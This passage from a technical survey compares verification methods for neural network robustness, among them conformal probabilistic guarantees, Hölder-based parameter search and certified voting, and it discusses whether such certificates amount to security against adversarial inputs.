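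The certificate is therefore useful only to someone who can replace the plain network with the vote, which is more robust. The user must still accept the extra computation and a small chance of error. Because the deployed vote uses a finite number of copies, a close result may also change when the vote is repeated on the same input.

### A guarantee for typical inputs

NNV's probabilistic mode gives a weaker guarantee about the original network. Tumlin and colleagues use conformal prediction, which uses errors measured on a test sample to draw conclusions about new inputs. NNV trains a simpler model to approximate the network, measures how much their outputs differ on random inputs from the perturbation set, and enlarges the simpler model's output set to allow for the difference.

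Using 9,230 test inputs gives at least 99.9% confidence that the enlarged set contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the same distribution. This is the minimum number of test inputs needed for that guarantee if the program ignores the single largest error.

The remaining 0.1% may include every input an attacker would choose. For example, a scan might have 32,768 voxels that can each change by up to 0.01, with a score that depends equally strongly on all of them. An attack pushes every voxel in the most harmful direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel, so the attack changes the score by about 300 times as much as a typical random input does. Sampling 9,230 inputs, or even billions, would almost certainly not find one that changes the score nearly as much as the attack.

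The conformal guarantee therefore suits random noise whose distribution is known, such as noise from a scanner, but it does not establish local robustness. Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector for flat images, and each property took about two minutes. The running time depends on how quickly the network runs, not on the number of unstable ReLUs, so the method would probably also finish on the kidney network that took days with star sets.

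### Searching the whole range with an estimated limit

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, keep the original network and try to cover every parameter value. Their method, H²V, evaluates the network at selected values and bounds the score between them using a limit on how fast it can change.

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 at 0 degrees and by 0.3 at 1 degree. If the lead can change by at most 0.4 per degree, it cannot fall below 0.2 anywhere between those angles, so the network is robust on that interval. With several parameters, H²V follows a Hilbert curve, a winding line that fills the parameter space, so it only has to search along one dimension. The limit on how fast the lead can change then takes a more general form, called a Hölder condition.

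H²V estimates the limit from the values it has computed, so the estimate can be too low. If the true limit in the example were 1.5 per degree, the lead could fall to −0.35 and the network could be wrong somewhere in the interval. DeepG avoids this problem because it computes its limit from the formula for the rotation.

Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound. Under those conditions, its guarantee is stronger than a vote's because it is deterministic and concerns the network itself. Otherwise, a verdict of "robust" may be wrong. Heuristics reduce this risk, and Zhang and colleagues found no wrong verdicts on a large set of problems from the verification competition and from SoundnessBench, which tests whether verifiers are sound. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but it does not prove that any individual verdict is correct.

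H²V's main advantage is that it scales to large networks. Zhang and colleagues applied it to image networks as large as ResNet152 and to large 3D networks that classify long video clips from Kinetics and UCF-101, and they describe the video results as the first of their kind. The networks in the VideoStar and STBP experiments were much smaller. H²V is probably the most practical option for a large 3D network and a disturbance with few parameters, provided the user checks that its soundness conditions hold.

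### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate gives a distance within which the answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right, so it can't be used to tell whether an input has already been attacked. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers during testing, but a deployed system has no labels to identify them.

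The objection is correct, but a certificate is still useful if the attacker's power is limited. Suppose a scanner's mount can turn by at most 5 degrees about the vertical axis, and the vote on the received scan has a certified radius of 8 degrees. The unturned scan lies within that radius, so the vote would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the turn did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when an attack is within the certified limit.

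They also warn that an attacker can choose a type of change that the certificate does not cover. This is a particular problem for point clouds. A certificate for a total movement of 0.1 in a cloud of 1,024 points does not cover the 0.01 box in 3DCertify's tests. A certificate for rotation does not cover stray points, and PointGuard does not cover a small rotation because it moves nearly every point.

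Another objection is that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows where no successful attack exists, so an attacker can skip that region when searching. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction is minor for an object classifier in a car, where there is no reason to publish a radius for each scan.

Their broader concern is that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other protections. They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They agree but answer that the benefit can disappear if users overestimate the protection. The second is that certificates are currently meant for specialists, who understand their limits. They respond that specialists also have to explain these limits to the people who decide whether to deploy a system.

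The first reply seems stronger for natural disturbances, such as rain or a tilted sensor, than for attacks, because an attacker can look for the one type of change that the certificate left out. The second reply is hard to accept because even a specialist could conclude from the abstract of *3DeformRS* that the certified angle was three times larger.
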